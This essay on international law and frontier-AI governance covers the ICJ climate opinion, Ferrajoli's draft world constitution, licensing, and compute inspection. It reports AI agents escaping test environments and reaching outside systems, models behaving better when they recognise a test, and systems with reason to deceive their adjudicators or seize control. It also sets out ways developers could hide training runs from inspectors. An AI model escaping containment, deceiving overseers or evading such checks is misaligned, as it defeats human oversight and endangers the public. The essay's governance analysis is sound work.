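Three weeks after the Inter-American Court published its opinion, the ICJ delivered its own. It called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*. The opinion is not binding, though Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance on existing obligations. According to the United Nations' published text, the Court held that states must use their best efforts to cut emissions, through legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and that this duty covers what private companies do. A state that makes these efforts but misses its target has not necessarily broken the law. Such a duty could be a guarantee in Ferrajoli's sense, though not in Bengio's sense of an assurance.

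The ICJ also said that how much diligence a state owes depends on scientific knowledge, the risk of harm and the urgency. For climate, it called the standard "stringent" because the best available science showed risks rising with every increment of warming. The Court took that science mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the participants in the case agreed were the best available. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so it is awkward for them to dispute the findings in court.

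### Obstacles for a case about AI

AI has no agreed scientific record like the one on climate change. Druzin and colleagues base their evidence of the danger largely on expert opinion, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first report only in July 2026. Its co-chair said that science cannot guarantee against catastrophe, from which a judge can learn that experts are worried and uncertain. AI research has not yet produced a finding comparable to the one that each increment of warming adds to the harm.

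The basic duty of due diligence probably still applies to AI. In the law of the sea, plausible indications of risk are enough to trigger the duty, and AI now has many, including developers' own warnings and the escape of agents from an OpenAI test environment in July 2026. The White House named the existential risk of artificial general intelligence in a 2023 research plan, which makes it hard for the United States to claim that the threat was unforeseeable. The stringent version of the duty is harder to apply to AI, because the ICJ derived the stringency from settled science. The case law therefore supports a duty to assess frontier models and to build a system that can act on the results, but not yet a duty to stop a training run because of a danger whose size nobody can estimate.

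Whether states owe duties to victims abroad matters mainly for catastrophes short of extinction. The Human Rights Committee holds that a state owes duties to people outside its territory when activities inside it have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on their lives. The United States rejects that reading, and China has signed but not ratified the Covenant. The European Court is also reluctant to extend states' duties abroad. On the day it decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it rejected *Duarte Agostinho*, a claim by six young Portuguese against 33 states, and held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them. However, if a model released in California could kill everyone, Californians would be among the victims, and their own government owes them protection under any of these readings. If the model could only cause an epidemic overseas, the case might depend on whether the state's duties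 extend abroad.

A more theoretical difficulty is whether states owe legal duties to people not yet born. General Comment 36 mentions future generations, but in *KlimaSeniorinnen* the European Court confined the legal duties to people now alive. Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and it is unclear whether someone who never exists can have had a right violated. A claimant can avoid this question by suing only on behalf of the living, but the court would then consider the deaths of everyone alive and leave out the loss of all later generations, which is the main reason many people regard extinction as worse than other disasters.

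Someone must also have standing, the right to bring the case. The four individual women who joined the Swiss association's claim failed because they were not affected intensely enough, and a risk that falls on all humans alike gives no individual a stronger claim than anyone else. An association might do better in Europe, but few frontier developers have their headquarters there. Individuals cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee about the United States. Another state could if, like the United States, it has accepted the Committee's procedure for complaints between states, but the Committee would issue only recommendations.

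States may also be able to invoke the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the ICJ held in 2025 that countries owe this duty to the whole international community when the harm is to the climate, so a state need not be specially injured to complain of a breach. The duty has roots outside environmental law. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A claimant who relied on that case would not need to prove that precaution is a general principle. The claimant would still need the defendant's consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has given the Court general consent. The UN General Assembly could request an advisory opinion without their agreement,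 as it did on climate.

Causation is in one respect easier to prove for AI than for climate change. Carbon comes from thousands of sources, so each emitter can argue that its share is negligible, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and one of them might cause a disaster alone. But scientists can measure the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide, while nobody can estimate how many deaths a given training run would cause, especially if the harm would require a later user's crime. Under the *KlimaSeniorinnen* test, however, a claimant would need to show only that testing or licensing had a real prospect of reducing the danger. A court could also find a breach of due diligence before any catastrophe, because such a breach does not depend on damage having occurred. Proof of causation would matter more in a claim for compensation.

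Private developers are less of an obstacle to applying human rights law than they seem, because states' positive obligations exist largely to deal with private conduct. Druzin and colleagues accept that international human rights law does not bind companies directly, and the corporate "responsibility to respect" these rights in the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights is not a legal obligation. But in *Portillo Cáceres v Paraguay* (2019), the Human Rights Committee found that Paraguay had violated the right to life after it failed to control toxic pesticides on large commercial farms and a farmer living nearby died. Paraguay's regulators knew the chemicals were poisonous, but a government that let AI laboratories set their own safety rules would otherwise be in a similar position.

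The argument is simpler for a state's own AI projects, because the duty not to take life arbitrarily applies to them directly. Druzin and colleagues add that no purpose could make human extinction proportionate. That is true of extinction itself, but a government would be defending a small chance of it, which is much harder to condemn.

### Building the right into the machine

The duties discussed so far fall on states, and through them on companies. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky 2022, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2023) proposes building constraints into AI systems as well. These constraints would be based on negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave out positive rights because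 there is no reason every AI system should help provide pensions or health care. They also think even authoritarian governments could agree on negative rights in this setting, since no regime wants machines attacking people in its streets.

Bajgar and Horenovsky propose an international convention that would list the protected rights. To give the list a definite meaning, they define a behaviour as compatible with human rights if and only if a particular adjudication system would judge it compatible. National courts would handle most disputes, and a specialised international agency with its own commissions would unify the decisions. The AI system would learn to predict those decisions, partly from case law, much as a company lawyer predicts how a judge will rule. It would then drop any plan with too high a risk of a violation.

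The proposal limits the risk of a violation by setting a penalty of M/t, where M is the largest reward the system can ever earn from its main task and t is the highest chance of a violation that its designers will tolerate. If M is 100 and t is one in a million, the penalty is 100 million. A plan that earns the full reward with a two-in-a-million chance of killing someone has an expected penalty of 200, so the system does better by doing nothing. If the chance is one in two million, the expected penalty is 50, and the system goes ahead with the plan.

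Bajgar and Horenovsky describe the divisor differently, as the probability with which the system should *respect* the right, but the formula works only if the divisor is the tolerated chance of a violation. With 99% as the divisor, the penalty would be about 101, and a plan with a 90% chance of a violation would still have a positive expected reward. The right to life does not supply a threshold of acceptable risk, so setting this engineering parameter means making the legislature's hardest choice. The formula also assumes that M is finite, and Bajgar and Horenovsky leave open whether every task has a bounded reward.

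The proposal has further limits, most of which Bajgar and Horenovsky state themselves. They offer a research agenda, not a working technical solution. They set military systems aside and assume that future systems will predict the consequences of their actions well. A country might ignore the convention, or negotiators might weaken it. One of the main open challenges, they say, is that a system trained to satisfy adjudicators has a reason to deceive or manipulate them. They suggest giving the adjudicators AI assistance and letting later, better-equipped panels revise old judgments. Revision could deter a system that expects to face those panels, but it would do little against one that could take control before they met, which is the case where the right to life matters most.

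In Ferrajoli's terms, the built-in constraint would be a primary guarantee and the adjudication system a secondary one. Both depend on a convention that does not exist. Druzin and colleagues try to make the proposal part of present law by arguing that the duty not to take life compels AI designers working for a state to build compliance in. They doubt that anyone knows how to do this, and say that if it proves impossible, states must reconsider whether their AI programmes are compatible with the right to life.

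Later research has mostly taken up the broader idea of AI systems that follow the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys this field and cites Bajgar and Horenovsky only in passing, among attempts to bring concepts from international law into AI design. It describes testing whether AI systems obey the law as a research area in its early stages, and several existing benchmarks cover narrow subjects such as EU data protection. It points to some official support for the idea in recent California and New York statutes, which refer to models engaging in conduct that would be murder or theft if a human did it. But the main American and EU regulations lack most of the mechanisms it recommends, such as testing a system's legal compliance before release.

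*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses a problem that any list of rights would face, which is that a model can read the same sentence in more than one way. One of its sample rules requires a model to "respect" everyone's privacy, family and property rights, while an alternative version requires it not to "infringe" them. A lawyer might read the first as demanding positive action and the second as demanding only restraint, and Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal depends on that distinction. For now, developers mostly write such rules themselves, and Kolt and colleagues complain that the public has too little say in them.

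## The draft Constitution of the Earth and its provisions on AI

States do not yet have a treaty through which to fulfil their duty to legislate together, but a draft exists. *Por una Constitución de la Tierra* (Ferrajoli, 2022) sets out a constitution for the planet in 100 articles. Ferrajoli wrote it for Costituente Terra, a movement that held its first assembly in Rome on 21 February 2020. When the pandemic stopped the group's planned seminars, its executive committee asked him for a text to discuss. In *Per una Costituzione della Terra* (2021), he said he hoped the draft would make it easier to debate and amend the main provisions. He reprinted it as an appendix to *Proyectar el futuro*, which came out in Italian in April 2025. Hart Publishing announced an English edition of the earlier book for October 2026, according to a bookseller's notice, Wildy's *Towards a Constitution of the Earth*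 (2026).

The draft has no legal force, and Ferrajoli calls it an ideal model of what a global public sphere ought to be. The Spanish legal philosopher García Pascual (2024), in *El futuro a través del derecho*, also reads it as an ideal for guiding policy. She adds that without a believable route to the goal, its supporters would be mere utopians. But Ferrajoli wrote tax rates, terms of office and voting rules into the text, so it is specific enough to test as a working design.

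### From rights to institutions

Article 8 would turn Ferrajoli's theory of rights into law, including the link between each right and its guarantees. His critics reject that link as a claim about what rights are, but they could hardly deny that a state that ratified article 8 had accepted it. The same article obliges the global institutions of government to create any missing guarantee bodies, and article 66 assigns this task to a General Assembly. A specific body would then be obliged to legislate, which is not the case in international law today. Article 9 prohibits everyone, including companies, from violating the liberty rights, one of which is the right to life.

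The draft covers goods as well as rights because Ferrajoli thinks the individualist language of rights is mostly inadequate for addressing ecological and nuclear threats. Articles 48 to 51 protect vital goods such as air, drinking water, vaccines and internet networks, and articles 52 to 58 restrict lethal goods. García Pascual considers this pairing one of the draft's main novelties.

The draft restricts lethal goods to different degrees. Nobody may make or possess nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the police keep a monopoly on firearms. Private companies may manufacture hard drugs with specific authorisation from a health body. Fossil fuels are taxed at 10% or more of their market value until 2030 and at 30% or more after that, and are banned from 2050. Article 52 also appears to ban the production of greenhouse gases outright, so a court would have to treat the fossil fuel rules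 as an exception.

The draft's institutions of government are rebuilt versions of the United Nations' own. Voters would elect the General Assembly every five years. Each state would get one representative for every 10 million people or part of that number, up to five, and then one for every further 50 million. The United States, with about 340 million people, would have 11 representatives, China 32 or 33, and the smallest states one each. The Assembly would choose the 15 states on the Security Council, also for five years. Under article 67, the Council would decide by majority and no state would have a veto. A state that has served would have to wait 20 years before serving again, so the United States and China, which host most frontier developers, could each sit on the Council for at most a fifth of the time.

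Ferrajoli regards the institutions of guarantee as far more important. The draft keeps and strengthens the World Health Organization and three other existing agencies, and adds new bodies for matters such as the environment and water. Article 72 separates all of them from government. Their office-holders serve a single seven-year term and are subject only to the constitution. An International Council for Human Rights chooses them from lists that the bodies themselves propose. The 13 other guarantee bodies, including the courts, each appoint three of the Council's 39 members. A government would therefore have little chance to appoint a lenient AI regulator.

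Under the principle of subsidiarity in Article 73, these global bodies step in only when national bodies are missing, lack the means, or ask for help because their means are inadequate. This makes sense for hospitals, but a country that houses a frontier developer could point to its own AI regulator and insist that no global body is needed. No article clearly names a court to settle that disagreement, because the constitutional court can resolve conflicts of competence only between global institutions.

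The constitutional court in article 88 would pass Kelsen's annulment test because it could strike down global rules, treaties and national laws that contradict the constitution. It would hear questions that arise in other proceedings, and a constitutional prosecutor could also raise them without waiting for a victim. Like existing constitutional courts, though, it could not supply a missing law. The draft's tribunal for system crimes could inquire into some failures to act, but it could not convict anyone.

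To pay for all this, the draft creates global taxes, including one of at least 5% a year on fortunes above $500 million. Article 99 reserves at least 10% of the planetary budget for each of six areas (police, health, food, education, the environment and the courts), which leaves 40% to be allocated by political decision each year. Article 72 relies on these reserved shares to give the guarantee bodies financial autonomy. A body without one is formally independent but must ask for its money every year.

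### Entry into force, amendment and exit

Under article 100, the draft would go to the UN General Assembly for changes and approval, and then to states for ratification. It would take effect 30 days after the thirtieth state ratified it. The 27 members of the European Union and any three other countries could bring it into force without the United States or China.

Thirty states are too few to satisfy the draft's rules for the Security Council. The Council needs 15 new members every five years, and each must then wait 20 years before serving again, so keeping every seat filled requires at least 75 states. A federation of 30 would run out of eligible members after ten years. Ferrajoli presumably expects many more states to join, but a working constitution should not depend on that.

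No article provides for amendment or withdrawal, which is a larger omission. Article 100 allows changes only before adoption. The consequences of the omission depend on whether the text is a treaty or a constitution, and it is meant to be both.

As a treaty, the draft Constitution would fall under the default rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. States could amend it by agreement, but an amendment would bind only those that accepted it. Two versions of the constitution could then be in force at once, and a state that hosted an AI developer could keep the version without AI provisions. Withdrawal would be difficult, because a state may leave a treaty with no exit clause only if all the other parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Ferrajoli would probably welcome that, since a guarantee is weak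 if a government can withdraw on a year's notice.

If adopted, the draft constitution could be almost impossible to amend. Ferrajoli's explanatory note attributes its rigidity to the constitutional court's power to annul conflicting rules. Article 33 also forbids any established authority to usurp the sovereignty of the people of the Earth, which an Assembly would arguably do if it rewrote the constitution by majority vote. Yet the text gives the people no procedure for amending it themselves.

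Permanence suits a ban on torture, because torture will be the same act in fifty years, but it suits a list of dangerous technologies badly, because the technologies will change. If the list of lethal goods left out a technology at ratification, the Assembly could pass an ordinary law about it, but a later Assembly could repeal that law. Anyone who wants the constitution to cover frontier AI should therefore seek its inclusion before adoption, with wording that allows for change.

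### What the articles cover

The draft mentions artificial intelligence once, in article 19. The article's first paragraph protects people from decisions about them that rest solely on algorithms. The second bans and punishes any application of AI or robotics "capable of violating" people's dignity, privacy and freedom. The article clearly covers a government that scores its citizens by machine, or an employer whose software dismisses workers with no human involved. Ferrajoli seems to have had such cases in mind, since the book's notes quote the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà on a "dictatorship of the algorithm", in which automated procedures replace the person who decides.

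For catastrophic risk, article 19 is both too broad and too narrow. Nearly every general-purpose model can reveal something private, so a literal reading would ban ordinary chatbots. A court would probably read the article more narrowly, perhaps to cover only applications likely to violate rights, but that reading might not cover a model with a small chance of causing mass death. The article's list also omits life and safety. And an "application" most naturally means a use of AI, so a company could train and store a dangerous model before the article applied.

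The list of lethal goods in article 52 includes nuclear weapons, other offensive weapons, "killer drones" and toxic waste, but not AI models. A drone that selects its own targets is covered only as a drone. If somebody uses a model to design a pathogen, the person who makes the weapon breaks article 53, which bans even experiments with biological weapons, but the developer that supplied the model has neither made nor possessed one. A prosecutor could not easily stretch the list to cover models, because article 21 allows punishment only for conduct that the law has defined precisely.

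Article 54 is the most promising provision for legal action to prevent human extinction. It prohibits activities that may cause irreversible damage to nature or destroy the diversity of forms of life, so a claimant would not have to wait for the damage to occur. Under Article 1, humanity is part of nature, so the ban arguably covers a training run that could end humanity. Article 1 also gives the present generation a duty to ensure that future ones "come into the world" and can survive in it. This goes well beyond *KlimaSeniorinnen*, where the European Court of Human Rights confined the legal duties to people now alive, and it would let a claimant raise the loss of all later generations in court.

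The other side could reasonably answer that Article 54 sits among rules on weapons, energy and waste, and that the agency that protects nature deals with matters such as forests, emissions and pollution. The article also sets no threshold of risk, so judges would have to choose *r*, the highest acceptable risk, themselves. It also fits some catastrophes poorly, because an engineered epidemic that killed a billion people, or an AI system that took lasting control of human affairs, might do no lasting damage to nature.

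Article 40 applies directly to companies, which may not use their economic freedom in a way that harms people's safety, health, freedom or dignity. It covers AI developers as well as chemical firms. But it refers to harm caused, while article 54 refers to harm that may follow, so a court could use article 40 against a company much more easily after an accident than before a training run.

Most AI rules exempt military systems. The draft closes this gap because article 77 abolishes national armies, so a member state would have no army for which to claim an exemption.

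The draft has no mechanism for inspecting AI. Article 85 creates a World Committee for Digital Communications, but its job is to protect rights in digital communications and to remove threats, insults and incitement from the internet. The committee has no power to test a model or enter a data centre, and no reserved share of the budget. The list of international crimes in article 89 does not mention AI.

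The Assembly could fill some of these gaps by ordinary law, because article 66 lets it legislate for all the federation's purposes, including guaranteeing present and future life on the planet. A developer could then challenge the law under article 17, which makes science free, and article 24, which forbids laws against actions that do not harm others or society. Under article 24, the developer would argue that a training run harms nobody until something goes wrong. The constitutional court might reject both challenges, but the outcome would be uncertain as long as the constitution did not mention dangerous models.

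### Where Ferrajoli ranks AI

A Peruvian law journal asked Ferrajoli whether constitutional limits should reach beyond the state to deal with generative AI, cryptocurrencies and the power of digital platforms. In *Estado de derecho y poder global*, Ferrajoli (2025) agreed that these are all global phenomena, but said that many others are "much more dramatic". He named climate change, the killing of Palestinians, and the war in Europe with its danger of nuclear holocaust. The two guarantees he considers most important are a ban on all weapons and public ownership of the planet's vital resources.

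He was asked about concentrated power, so his answer is not a considered judgment on whether AI could kill everyone, but it fits his other work. The introduction to his 2025 book lists dangers that nobody imagined in the 1940s, including pandemics, global warming and jihadist terrorism, but does not mention AI among them. A December 2025 notice for a talk on the book (Cultura Bologna, 2025) named three threats to humanity: nuclear war, global warming, and growing inequality and rights violations.

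Ferrajoli's reasons for a world constitution apply to AI better than his ranking suggests. In the 2022 book he borrows the Italian writer Carla Benedetti's distinction between nuclear war, which requires somebody's decision, and environmental collapse, which will happen because nobody decides to prevent it. An AI catastrophe could happen either way, through misuse or loss of control. In a newspaper extract from his next book, Ferrajoli (2025) argued that no state, however well armed, and no multinational, even one run by philanthropists, can deal with warming or disarmament alone. A cautious AI developer with less cautious rivals is in much the same position. His theory allows him to add AI to the list. He gave the interview before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and before Türk addressed the Human Rights Council.

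Other writers have begun to apply the draft to AI, but to address different dangers. In *Inteligencia artificial como problemática en la teoría de Luigi Ferrajoli*, the Colombian jurist Ibarra Sánchez sees AI as a source of power that lets those who control the algorithms become more influential than even states. He wants a planetary constitution to require transparency, human control and legal liability, and to add rights against algorithmic discrimination, but he doubts that rival powers will accept binding agreements. His short abstract does not discuss mass death or extinction. Human control is the requirement most relevant to those risks, but he presents it as protection against abuse and concentrated power. A company could meet most of his requirements with a well-documented but dangerous model.

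### The smallest amendment that would cover frontier AI

Adding "AI models" to article 52 would ban making, selling or possessing any of them, including translation software. The rule on hard drugs is a better pattern, because it forbids production except by those with specific authorisation. Frontier AI is more like a dangerous medicine than a nuclear weapon in this respect, since most people who want limits on it also want some of its benefits.

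A minimal amendment along these lines would change three articles and add one.

| Article | Change | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| New article 57 bis | Nobody may train, possess or release an AI model above a set danger threshold without specific authorisation. The General Assembly sets the threshold by law and reviews it every year. | A listed activity |
| 85 | The Committee for Digital Communications authorises and inspects these models and can suspend work on them, whether or not a national regulator exists. | A competent agency |
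| 99 | At least 1% of the planetary budget goes to this work. | Secure funding |
| 89 | Training, possessing or releasing such a model without authorisation becomes an international crime. | A route to court |

Placing the new article among the provisions on lethal goods would bring frontier AI within the global institutions' powers, because Article 62 gives them competence over prohibited goods. Constitutional rank would also protect the licensing system from the argument that it violates the freedom of science, although a company could still challenge a particular refusal.

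The Assembly has to set the threshold because of the draft's own rules on punishment. Article 4 requires laws to be as clear and precise as possible, and article 21 requires every criminal rule to be in a penal code. The term "dangerous model" would be too vague. A figure for computing power or a list of test results would probably be precise enough, but either would soon be out of date. If the Assembly reviews the threshold every year, the figure can stay out of a constitution that may be impossible to amend. The drawback is that the most important choice returns to elected politicians, who could set the threshold so high that no model ever reached it. The constitutional court could perhaps annul such a law for depriving article 57 bis of any effect, but it would need a standard for deciding when a threshold is too high.

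The words "whether or not a national regulator exists" override subsidiarity. Without them, the Committee would have to show that a national body was missing or inadequate before it could inspect anything, and a training run might finish while that was still in dispute.

The Committee is an odd choice of inspector, because people who are good at removing hate speech may not be good at testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons. A separate agency would do the work better, but it would need its own article and a place on the list in article 74. It would also raise the International Council for Human Rights from 39 members to 42, since each guarantee body appoints three. These small changes would be worth making if anyone ever takes the draft to the United Nations. The 1% is a placeholder and would come out of the unreserved 40%, so no other body would lose its share.

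The constitutional court needs no new powers. If article 57 bis were adopted, a national law that allowed unlicensed training would contradict the constitution, and the prosecutor could ask the court to annul it. Under the addition to article 89, the criminal court could try people who ignore the ban if their own state does not.

None of this would bind a country that stayed out. In a note to the 2022 book, Ferrajoli concedes that no nuclear-armed state has signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the same could happen with an AI rule. The amended draft would still give its members some leverage over developers elsewhere. Because article 57 bis covers possession and release as well as training, a company in a non-member country could not lawfully offer an unlicensed model inside the federation. If the members included most of Europe, the company would lose a large market for that model.

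The greater obstacle is everything else a state would have to ratify. A government that wanted only the AI rules would also have to abolish its army, accept a worldwide right to immigrate and agree to an 80% tax on income above $8 million. A separate treaty limited to the four AI provisions would be much easier to sign. But it would have to create its own independent inspectors and its own court, and a member could leave when the rules began to harm its interests unless the drafters forbade withdrawal.

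## Primary guarantees: bans, licences and inspection for frontier AI

In a treaty limited to frontier AI, a primary guarantee against catastrophe needs four parts: a defined prohibition or threshold, a licence for any exceptions, inspection by outsiders, and a power to halt companies that break the rules. Each part depends on the others. For example, refusing a licence achieves little if nobody would notice a secret training run.

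### Why prevention comes first

Courts cannot remedy an extinction, and the threat of a later penalty is a weak deterrent because no company could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a training run with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive. If each death is valued at only $1 million, the expected harm is $8 trillion. No one would be left to enforce a penalty after an extinction, but even if someone could, the company would lose at most its whole value. Its expected loss from a penalty is therefore at most $1 billion, so the run still looks profitable if it would bring in $2 billion.

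The company's executives would die in the catastrophe too, which should frighten them more than any fine. But it may not if they expect a rival to build the same model anyway.

Prevention can also cause irreversible harm. If a regulator delays a harmless model that would have sped up the search for a cure, some patients die waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives AI's benefits as one reason for rejecting a pause. He also thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers build and test their models, so people are wrong to treat it as fixed. If he is right, the law should mostly control how companies build AI, and ban only models that nobody knows how to build safely.

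Any check has to come while somebody can still act on the result. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, anyone can copy them and no court can recall them. For loss of control, the last chance to prevent it may come well before release. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported that models under test had got into other organisations' systems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

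### What to forbid

A prohibition has to specify an act that people can recognise before they commit it, but many red-line proposals specify a result instead. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a US bill that would create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, usually understood as AI far more capable than any human. A company does not know exactly how capable a model will be when it starts training it, so it could not tell whether it was breaking the ban until the model existed.

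OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a more gradual approach, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. It would set shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans and require developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Smaller steps make surprises less likely, though someone would still have to measure a model's capabilities. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact built on the principle that humans must always control AI. Drafters could derive prohibitions from that principle, but a company could not tell from the principle alone what it must stop doing.

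Lawmakers have therefore often used the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model as a stand-in for its danger. A developer can work this out in advance from the number of chips and the length of the training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an annotated draft treaty, also uses numerical thresholds, but according to its commentary, many of them should be treated as guesses. The commentary suggests that such details might be left out of the treaty itself, as they were in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, under which each country settled the details of inspection separately with the inspectorate.

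Any fixed number goes out of date as algorithms improve. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. Suppose this means developers need only a quarter as much computation each year to get the same result. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip achieves in practice.

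| Years after the law sets its threshold | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 720 |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 180 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 45 |

The trend could slow, and newer chips would make the numbers in the last column smaller still. But if anything like it continues, a threshold meant to keep a particular danger out of reach has to fall every year. Ball worries that, as the frontier moves up, a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary models and eventually catch smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. Legislators who want to cover only the frontier must instead raise the threshold.

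Thresholds also miss changes in method. Ball points out that many thresholds would not have covered the first reasoning models, which developers made by adding a large second stage of training to an existing model. He would regulate frontier firms instead of models, and would cover everything those firms build for internal use. This approach copes well with a model that changes every week, but it would still need a rule for which firms count as frontier firms, and it could miss a newcomer or a government laboratory.

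The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids part of this problem. It forbids members to hold any toxic chemical for hostile purposes, including chemicals that nobody had invented when states signed it. Separate lists specify which chemicals members must declare to inspectors. In 2019 the members added the Novichok nerve agents to those lists, but using them as weapons was already illegal. An AI treaty could similarly forbid anyone to train or release a model above a set level of risk, and use a computing threshold only to decide who must report to the regulator. An outdated computing threshold would weaken inspection without making a dangerous model legal. The drafters would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk, and prosecutors would find such a general ban hard to use in a criminal trial.

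### A licence before training or release

Under a licensing rule, a company may not start training until the regulator agrees, so inaction by the regulator blocks training that would otherwise be allowed unless somebody objected. This matters most when the regulator is slow, short of staff or unsure. Licensing also settles who bears the burden of proof, which the right to life leaves open.

Before training, there is no model to test, but the regulator can examine the developer's security, past incidents, results with smaller models and forecast of what the new model will do. The developer supplies all of this evidence, and the forecast may be wrong. Before release, testers can examine the model itself, but they find only the dangers they look for. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than afterwards.

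Between training and release, companies use new models internally, often to help build the next ones. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A law that required a licence only for release would leave such models unregulated during internal use, when loss of control may be most likely.

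China has had something close to a release licence since 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the public, companies there must assess its security and register it with the internet regulator. The rules largely concern the content chatbots may produce, and they do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public.

Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough to run a good licensing system. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, and the certifiers would compete over costs, standards and methods of checking. Competition could well produce better tests than a single agency would. But joining would be voluntary, so the company most willing to take risks could stay outside and accept the risk of being sued. The scheme is therefore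 not a primary guarantee in Ferrajoli's sense.

### How inspectors could check

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that the law can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The verification and auditing methods would have to work on a company that is hiding something, and perhaps on a government that is helping it.

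Chips are the easiest thing to count because a few factories make nearly all the most advanced ones. A registry could record each chip at manufacture and track it through every sale. Data-centre owners would report their holdings, and inspectors would compare serial numbers on a random sample. It would be hard to account for chips sold before the registry opened, smuggled chips, and chips that a country made itself and did not report. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. This would help inspectors find a large undeclared site, but not the 45 chips in the last row of the table.

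Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. A developer could declare each large training run beforehand, with its location, dates and planned number of operations. Inspectors would then draw up a balance, much as an accountant reconciles a stock of goods:

capacity = declared training + service to customers + idle time + unexplained use

Ten thousand chips of the kind in the example can perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If their owner declares no training, and the records show that customers used 60% of the capacity while 10% stood idle, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations remain unexplained. If efficiency improved at Ball's rate, that many operations would be enough a year later to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁵ today.

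Service to customers is the hardest entry to verify. In much of today's training, a model produces answers and a program scores them. From outside the data centre, this looks a lot like answering customers. A developer could also split a training run among several sites and keep each site below the reporting threshold.

On-site inspectors could test a developer's declarations by reading logs, questioning staff and repeating part of a declared training run. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so inspectors could take one copy, train it on the declared data and check whether the result matches the next copy. A large mismatch would suggest a false declaration. Inspectors would also need the chip balance, because a match would prove little about runs that the developer never declared. They would see trade secrets and sometimes military secrets, and a leak of the weights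 could give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it. States would therefore have to trust the inspectors' security, as well as accept the burden of so much surveillance.

The alternative is to rely on what companies report, and Soares gives an example of how that can fail. In May 2026 OpenAI models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, and the European Commission has acknowledged that the company did not.

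### The nuclear and chemical inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. Since 1997 states have been able to accept an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there.

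The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects weapons stockpiles and chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can block the inspection. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because each feared a request in return.

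The IAEA's worst failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear centre, and checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA did much better in North Korea in 1992. The government said it had separated plutonium from spent fuel once, but inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times.

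The main success of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is disarmament. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, including the American and Russian ones, a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. It failed in Syria. The country joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Ltamenah in 2017.

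Iraq and Syria both hid what they did not declare, and an AI developer would find hiding easier in some respects.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Falls as algorithms improve | One copy |
| Can people copy it? | No | No | Yes, on ordinary storage |
| Where it comes from | A few kinds of large plant | A few factories | Any sufficiently large set of chips |
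| What gives it away | Radiation and traces on surfaces | Power use and heat at large sites | Almost nothing |
| Lawful uses | Few | Very many | Very many |

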